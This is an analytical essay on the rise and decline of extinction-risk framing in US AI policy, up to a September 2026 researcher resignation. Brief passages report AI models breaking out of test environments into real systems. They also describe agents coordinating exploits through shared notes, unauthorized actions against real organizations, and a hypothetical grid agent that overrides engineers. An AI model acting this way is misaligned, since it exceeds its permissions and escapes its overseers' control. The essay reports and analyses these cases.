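# Existential-risk framing in the US AI policy debate and whether it lasts

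## What catastrophic-risk framing is and how to tell whether it lasts

Catastrophic-risk framing means arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) primarily in terms of the danger that it could cause mass death or escape human control, and at worst end the human species. Since 2023 a number of researchers, company executives and politicians have made this argument to policymakers in Washington. Their opponents are technology leaders who hold the deregulatory position, which is that government should place few or no binding rules on AI development. Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, yet few name it among the country's main problems, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Political scientists have seen much the same combination with other issues, such as pollution, and their explanations are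 a reasonable place to start.

The feared catastrophes come about in two main ways. Somebody might use a capable model to do harm that used to take a skilled team, such as making a pathogen or disabling a power grid. Or developers might lose control of a system that pursues goals they never intended and resists correction. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as its example of the loss-of-control argument. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, would wipe out humanity if it had the wrong goals, either on purpose or as a side effect. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic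 but not existential. The difference matters in politics because a legislator can vote for rules against engineered pathogens while thinking that talk of extinction is silly.

### Five frames for one technology

Sociologists use the word *frame* for the schema through which people interpret something and decide how to act on it, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses this concept to study talk about AI. For a policy debate, it is enough to define a frame as a choice of problem, cause and remedy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) recounts how, over five decades, people have treated tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults are free to use, and as an epidemic. People who see an epidemic will not propose the same policies as people who see an export industry.

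Catastrophic risk has at least four rivals in the American debate over AI.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death or loss of human control | Systems that outrun anyone's ability to control their goals or their users | Mandatory testing, limits on development, international agreements |
| Present harms | Bias, surveillance, exploitation of workers | Corporate power and existing inequality | Rules on current uses, refusal of harmful systems |
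| Jobs | Lost work and lower pay | Employers who replace staff with software | Retraining, income support, limits on replacement |
| Competition with China | A rival state in the lead | American delay, leakage of chips and know-how | Export controls, faster construction, public investment |
| Innovation | Growth and cures that never arrive | Regulation and pessimism | Few rules |

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three of these camps by reading one text from each: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts marginalized communities first. The texts differ on who should act as much as on what might go wrong. MIRI wants governments to coordinate a halt or strict limits. Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets and treats regulators as an obstacle. DAIR would give communities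 a say over the technology, including the right to refuse it. One manifesto per camp is a small sample, and MIRI's position is extreme even within its camp; many people who argue from catastrophic risk would accept safety tests and incident reports. Oldenburg and Papyshev also treat geopolitical advantage as part of the general case for speed. In Washington it needs a separate category, because fear of China can also justify heavy intervention, such as controls on chip exports.

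A politician can hold several of these frames at once, but the remedies conflict, and much of the dispute is about how fast AI should be developed. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that whether to slow AI development down or speed it up was one of three main debates. They also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame.

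### Why public attention comes and goes

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public attention to American domestic problems usually moves through five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the condition already exists and may alarm some experts, but the public pays little attention. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public and creates "euphoric enthusiasm" about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people realize how much money a fix would take and what those who benefit from the current situation would have to give up. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars, which people like. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the threat, and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is starting to draw attention. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets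 only occasional attention, though still more than before its discovery, and the institutions that government created during the alarm almost always survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of the War on Poverty, was still running programs after poverty had faded as a public issue.

Downs thought that a problem tends to go through this cycle if most people do not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that cause it bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and if it does not stay exciting. AI catastrophe fits the first two conditions fairly well. Nobody has yet lived through one, so daily experience cannot hold people's attention on it, and AI benefits many companies and users, including powerful companies. It is less clear whether AI catastrophe meets the third condition. Extinction is an exciting subject, but so were the riots on the nightly news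 in the 1960s, and Downs observed that interest in their causes dropped sharply once the coverage stopped.

Downs's theory therefore implies that alarm about AI will rise and then fade as people realize what they would have to give up to slow it down. But one of his assumptions fits AI poorly. He thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, while people who fear AI catastrophe think the danger grows with each more capable model. If they are right, attention could fall while the danger rises, and new scares could keep restarting the cycle.

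Downs was also vague about whether the public sees the costs before or after government acts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed this and explained that the order matters because, if government acts first, the surge of interest has already produced programs and agencies that remain after the interest fades. They coded 2,071 events in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between March 1933 and mid-1982. This activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern, then fell, but not to its old level. In five policy areas, including defense, welfare and transportation, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, shows almost no such gain in their figures, and the federal government was growing for much of the period anyway,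 so the 66 percent probably overstates the effect.

### Windows and focusing events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy. It describes three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, statistics, feedback on existing programs or a crisis lead officials to see a condition as something they should address. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop possible solutions, often for years, until a few look feasible and affordable. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, lobbying and the national mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognized problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before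 anyone uses them.

Kingdon distrusted the phrase "an idea whose time has come" because it leaves out the preparation. Advocates, he wrote, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a suitable problem appears. For a danger that has not happened yet, this account is more hopeful than Downs's because it doesn't require a disaster. A change of party control can create the political will to act, and a warning can be enough of a problem if officials believe it. But advocates need to already have a proposal that a committee could pass. Someone who wants Congress to halt superintelligence and someone who wants it to make companies publish safety plans may share the same fear, but a requirement to publish safety plans is far easier to write into a bill.

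Kingdon also coined the term *focusing event* for the push that a problem often needs before officials notice it. He used it loosely, to cover a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definition, which covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or point to possible future harm, that concentrate the harm on a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but do not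 often change policy.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, argues that large events turn into symbols, and that each side gives the symbol the meaning it needs. This largely abandons his earlier view that focusing events make the causes of a problem clearer. The political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, so the industry could present it to Congress as a success for layered safety systems. An AI accident that stopped short of catastrophe would invite the same argument, with one side calling it a warning and the other pointing out that the safeguards had held.

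Some dangers cause concern before any accident happens. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, DeLeo calls these "anticipatory problems" and studies three: nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. Public health dangers, at least, tend to come to officials' attention through indicators that build up over time. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that Covid-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press without meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They add that fast-mounting indicators can work much like an event, as with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. By analogy, a smaller accident that people read as a warning, or a quick run of alarming test results, might draw attention to AI without a catastrophe.

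Whether an expert warning counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. An open letter that caught on would qualify under Kingdon's loose usage, but not under Birkland's, because he wants the definition to exclude symbols and anything advocates can plan in advance. His account of what follows a burst of attention is still useful, whatever the source. People who want change hurry to attach their proposal to the event. Their opponents try to delay action until the public moves from alarm to counting the costs, which is Downs's third stage, because delay can block a proposal as effectively as a vote against it.

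### Four measures of political durability

Political durability is how much of its attention, belief, coalition and legal effect a framing keeps after the event that made it prominent has passed. These four can change independently, so each needs its own measure.

Researchers can measure attention by counting news stories, web searches and speeches. DeLeo and colleagues, for example, counted stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*. Attention also includes salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Pollsters measure salience when they ask people to name the country's biggest problem, whereas questions about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or whether government should require safety tests, measure belief.

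Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that pollution had largely vanished from people's lists of the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. A low rank for AI on such a list is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped fearing it. Nor does fear in a poll reliably show that anyone will change their vote over AI.

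Coalition means who will vote for the remedy. Roll calls, cosponsors, endorsements and what happens to candidates who take up the cause give some idea of this. Law means what is legally binding. A voluntary commitment, a company's promise to government that carries no legal penalty if broken, doesn't count. Even a statute may count for little, since DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws that follow a disaster do little more than send extra money to existing programs. It therefore helps to ask what a company must now do that it could previously skip, and who can make it comply.

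Downs observed that parts of a faded issue may become attached to the problem that replaces it. If Congress required safety tests and justified them as a way to compete with China, the law would provide some protection against catastrophe, but it would hardly show that the catastrophic-risk framing had lasted.

Suppose that one April an AI agent running a regional power grid cuts off three million people for two days and keeps overriding the engineers who try to restore supply. National newspapers go from 40 stories a week about AI catastrophe to 900. A senator has had a bill ready for two years that requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents and admit federal inspectors, and it passes in October with votes from both parties. Eighteen months later, attention has collapsed, with newspapers down to 45 stories a week and no candidate mentioning the blackout. Public belief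 has roughly held, as the share of people who tell pollsters that AI could cause a catastrophe has slipped only from 60 percent to 54. The coalition has thinned because half the bill's sponsors have moved on to housing. The law is intact, so inspectors still visit every quarter and a company that hides an incident still faces a fine. If the senator had started drafting only in April, attention and support might well have faded before the bill could pass.

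## How extinction warnings rose and lost ground in Washington, 2023 to August 2026

### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people who had given AI little thought were using it. Until then, the argument that AI could end humanity had come mostly from philosophers and a few research institutes. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his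 own AI company that July.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another neural network pioneer, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. Unlike the pause letter, which had proposed a remedy that almost nobody in power wanted, the new statement gave officials what Kingdon would call a problem without a policy, and this made it easy to sign.

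Congress and the White House moved quickly by Washington's standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already asked senators for a licensing agency, and in July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, opened the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings at which executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates briefed senators. He ran them with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, where Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. By his account, every guest raised a hand. The eighth forum, in December, had "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title.

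The forums led to a roadmap, which the four senators published in May 2024. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development and left it to the committees to write any rules, but Congress passed none for frontier models.

### What Biden's order required

President Joe Biden had acted without waiting for Congress. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained or planned to train a very large model. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft, name whoever held its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and share their safety test results.

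The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations over a model's entire training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Officials can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do, but the count is a crude measure because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. When Biden signed the order, no company had publicly disclosed a training run as large as 10^26 operations.

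Biden's order required companies to report test results but not to get permission, so a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered three abilities: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last of these brought the loss-of-control argument into a presidential order. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also lists provisions on competition, privacy, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Because Biden had put several rival frames into one document, a politician who disliked any of them had a reason to oppose the whole order.

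Days later the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute, whose staff would test models with the developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute early access to their models. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but had not finished it when Biden left office.

### The reversal of 2025

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which they called dangerous and full of "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he ordered officials to find what their agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo anything that hindered American AI dominance.

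The first in a series of international AI summits, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

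In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list did not include Biden's third danger, a model that evades human control. The word "demonstrable" made that danger hard to add, because nobody could yet demonstrate it outside experiments.

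The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were about removing rules, building data centers faster and selling American AI abroad, but others would have fitted into Biden's order. The plan recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It even recommended funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior it cannot predict.

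Fear of misuse largely survived 2025, framed as a matter of national security, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Loss of control remained a topic for research grants, while extinction disappeared as a topic. Developers no longer had to report to the federal government on any of these dangers. In December, Trump turned against state AI laws as well.

### How software flaws brought testing back

In the main AI dispute of early 2026, which had little to do with catastrophe, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump responded in February by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until late March, had accused Anthropic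 of using "fear-mongering" to seek regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to its own advantage.

On April 7 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a small group of firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems first. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

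Nobody had yet attacked a bank with Mythos. But engineers can confirm a flaw in an operating system, unlike a forecast of extinction. Such a flaw is also the kind of mounting indicator that DeLeo and colleagues thought could prompt action as a disaster would. Cybersecurity had not been a priority for this White House. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, noted that Trump had cut the budget and staff of the federal agency responsible for it. Still, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes Mythos as speeding up policy work that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was already leading.

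By May 20 officials had drafted an executive order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes weeks of wrangling behind it. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Hassett compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, and Wiles publicly rebuked him. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to require government approval of powerful models before release.

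Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order might "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and one of its sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. But Musk denied pressing for the delay, and some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives simply could not attend. The industry was divided, however, with OpenAI and Anthropic both supporting the order.

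Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has three main parts:

- The Treasury and the security agencies set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs.
- The National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models".
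- Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

Another clause rules out interpreting the order as authorizing compulsory licensing. The benchmark is also narrower than Biden's definition. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it, even if it could design a pathogen or deceived its operators.

The administration acted far more forcefully on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and also worked on rival models. The government never published the directive,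 as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. It lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The June 2 order had made such testing optional, but for Anthropic it had become a condition of staying in business.

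The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by mid-July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

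The White House finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August and refused to publish it. Days earlier, companies had disclosed that their AI had broken into other firms' systems during tests. The June order had set a 60-day deadline that ran out on August 1, so the timing doesn't show that the break-ins prompted the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives details. OpenAI's agents, stuck on security tasks, had left notes for one another in a software repository, then shared partial exploits and divided the work. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by two American models against real people and organizations, though its staff had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. These incidents come much closer to loss of control than anything officials could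 point to in 2023. However, the American tests measure how good a model is at hacking and provide little evidence about whether it will hack when nobody asked it to.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, reports an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts such models after release. The exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. It makes more sense as a way to avoid slowing American companies that compete with China's open models.

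Congress was also becoming more active, partly because the White House was improvising. In early June members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put a civilian agency in charge of frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, objected to oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Gao (2026) reported in *White House Summons AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of August.

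### Why the warnings lost ground in 2025

A change of party is the explanation that best fits the dates. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order six months before Trump took office, and he did so on his first day. But party cannot explain everything, because the Senate had already lost its urgency by May 2024, while Democrats controlled it. Extinction was also not a partisan cause in 2023, when two Republicans helped run the forums. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found a similar pattern in state legislatures. Legislators of both parties cooperated on AI while the issue was new, but cooperation became harder as AI got tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Biden's order tied AI to several such subjects, including discrimination and labor.

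The absence of a visible disaster explains the slow loss of interest before the election better than the sudden break after it. By 2024 people had used chatbots for over a year and nothing terrible had happened, so alarm faded roughly as Downs would expect. The lack of a disaster also helps explain why the repeal did Trump so little political harm. If a model had helped someone attack a hospital network in December 2024, Trump would have found it harder to abolish safety reports in January.

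Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation than its prominence in speeches suggests. Biden had restricted chip exports to China a year before he signed his order, so he evidently thought the United States could compete and require safety reports at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, on the day of the repeal, and American stock investors did not panic until a week later. R1 may well have hardened the tone in Paris and in the Action Plan, but it came too late to have caused the repeal.

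The effect of industry access is the hardest to separate from that of party, because both changed at about the same time. Marc Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto calls for unrestrained development, endorsed Trump in the same month that the platform appeared, and Sacks got his White House post before the inauguration. Executives' language had also been changing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyzed 14 texts by leading AI executives from 2017 to 2025 and found that the texts grew more polarized, and on the whole more trusting of technology, after ChatGPT appeared. But 14 texts cannot show that executives changed policy, and some of the companies with the best access in 2023 had used it to ask for regulation.

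The events of 2026 partly test this account. The president, his party and the rivalry with China stayed the same, yet the White House went from removing rules to deciding who could use a model. The main change was that officials could now see a danger for themselves. Sacks's departure from his post may have helped, but he still had enough influence in May to help stop the signing of the order. Its opponents could delay it for only twelve days, although by then the testing period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

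## The alarm of September 2026 and the government's response

### A resignation, and colleagues who agreed with it

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one user can produce several, so the audience was probably much smaller,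 though still very large for a resignation letter.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to build such systems. He left the industry and gave up his Anthropic shares while the company was preparing to go public, which probably cost him a lot of money.

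On Wednesday Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved, and wrote that "if that happens then most people could die."

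The heads of the same companies had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, so the belief was not new. This time the warnings included dates and a probability, and the person in charge of the work admitted that he had no solution. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment that nobody can check against data, but he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan. Axios observed that a figure like his can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

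During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both had paused some of their evaluations. Even people who knew nothing about alignment could therefore connect Coxon's warning with events from a few weeks earlier.

TIME ran the story on September 15 as *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). By then, objections had started. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had suggested that somebody "orchestrated" the resignation.

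### What members of Congress proposed

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans, Solender (2026) reported on September 11 in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their responses ranged from a finished bill to a single post on X.

| Proposal | Who made it | What it would do | How far along it was |
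|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Make developers build in a shutdown that a human can activate | Bill already introduced |
| Pause and ban | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Bill promised "soon" |
| Select committee | Sen. Ruben Gallego (D-Ariz.) | Create a bipartisan committee for AI alone | Idea put to colleagues |
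| Special session | Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (R-Fla.) | Convene Congress to discuss AI and the country's future | Post on X |

Only the bills from Lieu and Moran and from Sanders and Casar would have changed what a developer may do, and they differ greatly. A kill switch helps if the operators notice a problem in time and the system has not copied itself to a machine they don't control. It does much less to stop someone from deliberately misusing a model. A ban on superintelligence would address Coxon's fear directly, but the law would have to define superintelligence, and the United States would have to accept that China might keep developing it.

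Moran's position shows how far some Republicans were willing to go. He had backed the kill switch, but he responded to the alarm by saying that "we need AI to flourish" and that Congress should be deliberate and prudent. Sanders, who had found an unlikely ally on AI in Steve Bannon, wanted to stop the most advanced work. The two senators agreed that Coxon had a point, but they remained just as divided over what to do about it.

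A select committee was the least controversial idea because it did not commit Congress to any particular policy. Congress creates such committees for a single subject, often to investigate and recommend, while the permanent committees keep the power to write bills. Lieu had pitched one privately to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, had not decided whether to set one up if his party won the majority. Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. One senior Democrat who did not share the alarm, and said of Coxon "I think he's wrong," still liked the idea because the panel could learn about AI and spare the lawmaker's own staff the work.

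The Senate also had a bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release. The White House's draft order of May had set the period at 90 days, and the version Trump signed in June set it at 30. The bill's bigger change would have been to put early access into statute, which a later president could not cancel by executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. The Senate can pass most bills quickly only when nobody objects, so supporters of a contested bill need floor time, which the majority's leaders control.

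The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's letter with getting three senators who had disagreed sharply about AI to support a single bill. That is an achievement for a post on X, but most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Why Congress went home without a law

The calendar is the obvious explanation. When Coxon posted, the House had only four days in session left before the November 3 election, all in the following week, followed by a six-week recess. Even the Patriot Act took Congress more than six weeks to pass after the September 11 attacks.

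But congressional leaders set the calendar, and they can call members back. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote in those four days on a narrow bill to regulate data centers, and he gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Congress also returned after the election and had still passed no general law on frontier models by early December. The leaders' priorities therefore explain the lack of a law better than the shortage of days does.

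Concern about jurisdiction mattered less. Some members privately disliked the select committee because it might take subjects from their own committees. That could slow a new panel, but it does not explain why the existing committees failed to send a bill to the floor.

Democrats had their own reason to wait, since they could not schedule a vote. Many spoke of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a chamber, and Representative Joe Morelle of New York called it a top priority "in the next Congress." Waiting also meant that supporters had to sustain interest in the cause for months after the event that triggered it, and Birkland's work on disasters suggests that such a delay usually helps the opponents. The industry had split over a voluntary order as recently as May, although Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio thought the matter was simple because "everyone, including the industry, wants to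 be regulated."

### Whether the event or the preparation mattered more

People had been preparing for a moment like Coxon's post, though it seemed sudden. On September 16, The Washington Post reported on the years of lobbying that preceded it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described part of the effort in April. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field had plenty of research and now needed people to explain it to the public. He appeared in a viral video with Sanders about superhuman AI, and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Sanders answered Coxon within a day, returning to an argument he had been making for months.

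Other groups also had requests ready. A *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, asked Trump to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Coalitions usually need time to agree on a letter, so the signatories had probably settled on that demand before they heard of Coxon. This fits Kingdon's description of advocates who lie in wait with their solutions.

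Sacks saw something more sinister in the preparation. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported the next day that allies of Anthropic back several organizations that issue warnings about AI. Such funding links show who pays for advocacy, but they are not evidence that anybody arranged a resignation. Coxon accused Anthropic itself of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan. It would be strange for Anthropic to organize such criticism shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. The date was also a poor choice for someone who wanted a bill, because the House was about to leave for six weeks. It better suited someone who wanted an election issue, but that alone does not prove that the timing was planned.

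Earlier resignations suggest that an insider's exit is not enough by itself to set off a rush of proposals. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to products. Schumer's group published its roadmap that same week, but no such rush followed. By 2026, models were far more capable and had broken into real systems, current employees were willing to back the colleague who left, and a public campaign had been running for months. Because these changes happened together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

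Preparation was not enough either. Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill, and Sanders had made his video, before Coxon was known outside the industry, and congressional leaders had felt no need to respond. The resignation probably determined when Congress talked about extinction, and the earlier work probably determined what members had ready to propose, but neither gave members control of the schedule.

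### The White House Accord

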